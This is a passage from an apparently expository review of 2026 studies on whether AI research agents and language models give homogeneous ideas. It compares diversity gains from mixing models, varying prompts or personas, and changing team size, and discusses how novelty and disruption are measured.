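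Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request look similar even when they express different ideas. In their tests, 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs collected by Jiang and colleagues passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves to some extent, but without answers from people we can't tell whether they do so more than people. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers still used a river. The others included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, which suggests that better prompts could bring out alternatives the models already produce.

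### Ways to keep a group varied

Using several models helps a little. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) estimates the number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten. It uses papers from AI4Mat, a workshop on AI in materials science, and from the journal PLOS Biology.

| Source of the ten hypotheses | AI4Mat | PLOS Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
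| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Replacing one model with ten added less than one distinct hypothesis, while starting from ten different papers more than doubled the number. Some of the increase in the last row was inevitable, since hypotheses about different papers are bound to differ. But the result suggests that a company with a thousand agents would get more variety by giving them different problems than by buying models from more suppliers.

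Mixing models also brought modest gains in other tests. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, the gap with human papers was about a third smaller when the ideas compared came from different language models instead of the same one. Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in groups told to act as doctoral students. The score rose from 2.8 to 3.4 over 20 topics, though a test on five topics showed no gain.

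Results from product design are more encouraging. Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models for new products that college students could buy for less than $50. Newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, so the 2024 figures may overstate the problem today. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, or giving a model different personas and constraints, raised variety almost to the human level. Research ideas may be harder to vary, because they also have to fit what is already known.

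Developers could also tailor each agent's instructions to a different researcher's background. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model suggested one project for each of 24 researchers, and the suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups. This sample is too small to show whether a much larger group would get similarly varied suggestions. A model that picked at random from only 200 ideas would also give about 22 or 23 different ones in 24 tries, but it could never give a thousand researchers more than 200.

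Agents may vary more in how they answer a question than in which question they choose. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that agents carrying out whole empirical studies used diverse methods but got consistent results. Using different methods is a useful check on a result, but it doesn't open a new direction if every agent is studying the same question.

### Novelty and the number of agents

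Su and colleagues came closest to testing whether larger AI teams are less original. They varied the number of agents that discussed and wrote a research abstract, and novelty peaked at eight agents. They consider this consistent with the finding that small human teams produce more disruptive work. The two results match only loosely, because disruption in the human data falls as soon as a second author is added, while novelty in this study rose until there were eight agents.

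Their measure of novelty also differs from disruption. It is

(distance from older papers × citations to similar newer papers) ÷ distance from those newer papers.

An abstract therefore scores well if it is unlike past work and close to newer work that many people cite. An idea that nobody else was pursuing would be far from the newer papers and score badly, although it might be the most disruptive of all. The measure correlated at 0.52 with experts' ratings of novelty, so it captures some of what they meant by novelty.

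Chen and Zhang found no clear relation between novelty and team size in teams of two to eight agents. The share of unique ideas fell as teams grew, while the share of high-quality ideas was highest in teams of four to seven. However, the number of agents in their system depends on the paper the team starts from, so large and small teams worked from different papers. Comparisons of human teams have the same problem.

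Larger groups produced slightly more variety in experiments by Chen and colleagues. When they increased each group from three agents to seven, the average variety score rose from 3.1 to 3.3, a 7 percent gain from more than twice as many agents. They didn't test whether the extra agents would have added more variety as separate groups.

People can also find the ideas of AI teams more original than those of human teams. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), five raters judged solutions to six creative problems without knowing who had produced them. Teams of three or six agents scored 0.53 for novelty, against 0.31 for human teams of the same sizes. AI teams also scored higher than single agents for overall creativity, but this comparison used only the best arrangement of agents for each model, which favours the teams. The raters judged each idea separately,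 so a team could have scored well by repeating one good idea.

No study seems to have measured how disruption varies with the size of an AI team. The disruption index relies on later citations, so researchers would need papers that AI teams published years ago. They would also need to know how many agents worked on each paper, which author lists don't record.

AI has already produced results that experts consider new and important. Hao and colleagues mention AlphaFold, whose developers shared a 2024 Nobel Prize, and a system that discovered new ways to multiply matrices. The matrix system shows how useful it is to be able to fail quickly, since a computer can check a proposed method immediately and discard thousands that don't work. AlphaFold learned from many known protein structures, which fits the pattern that AI does best where data are plentiful. But both were specialised systems built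 for problems that people had already chosen, so their success doesn't show which problems a large group of agents would choose.
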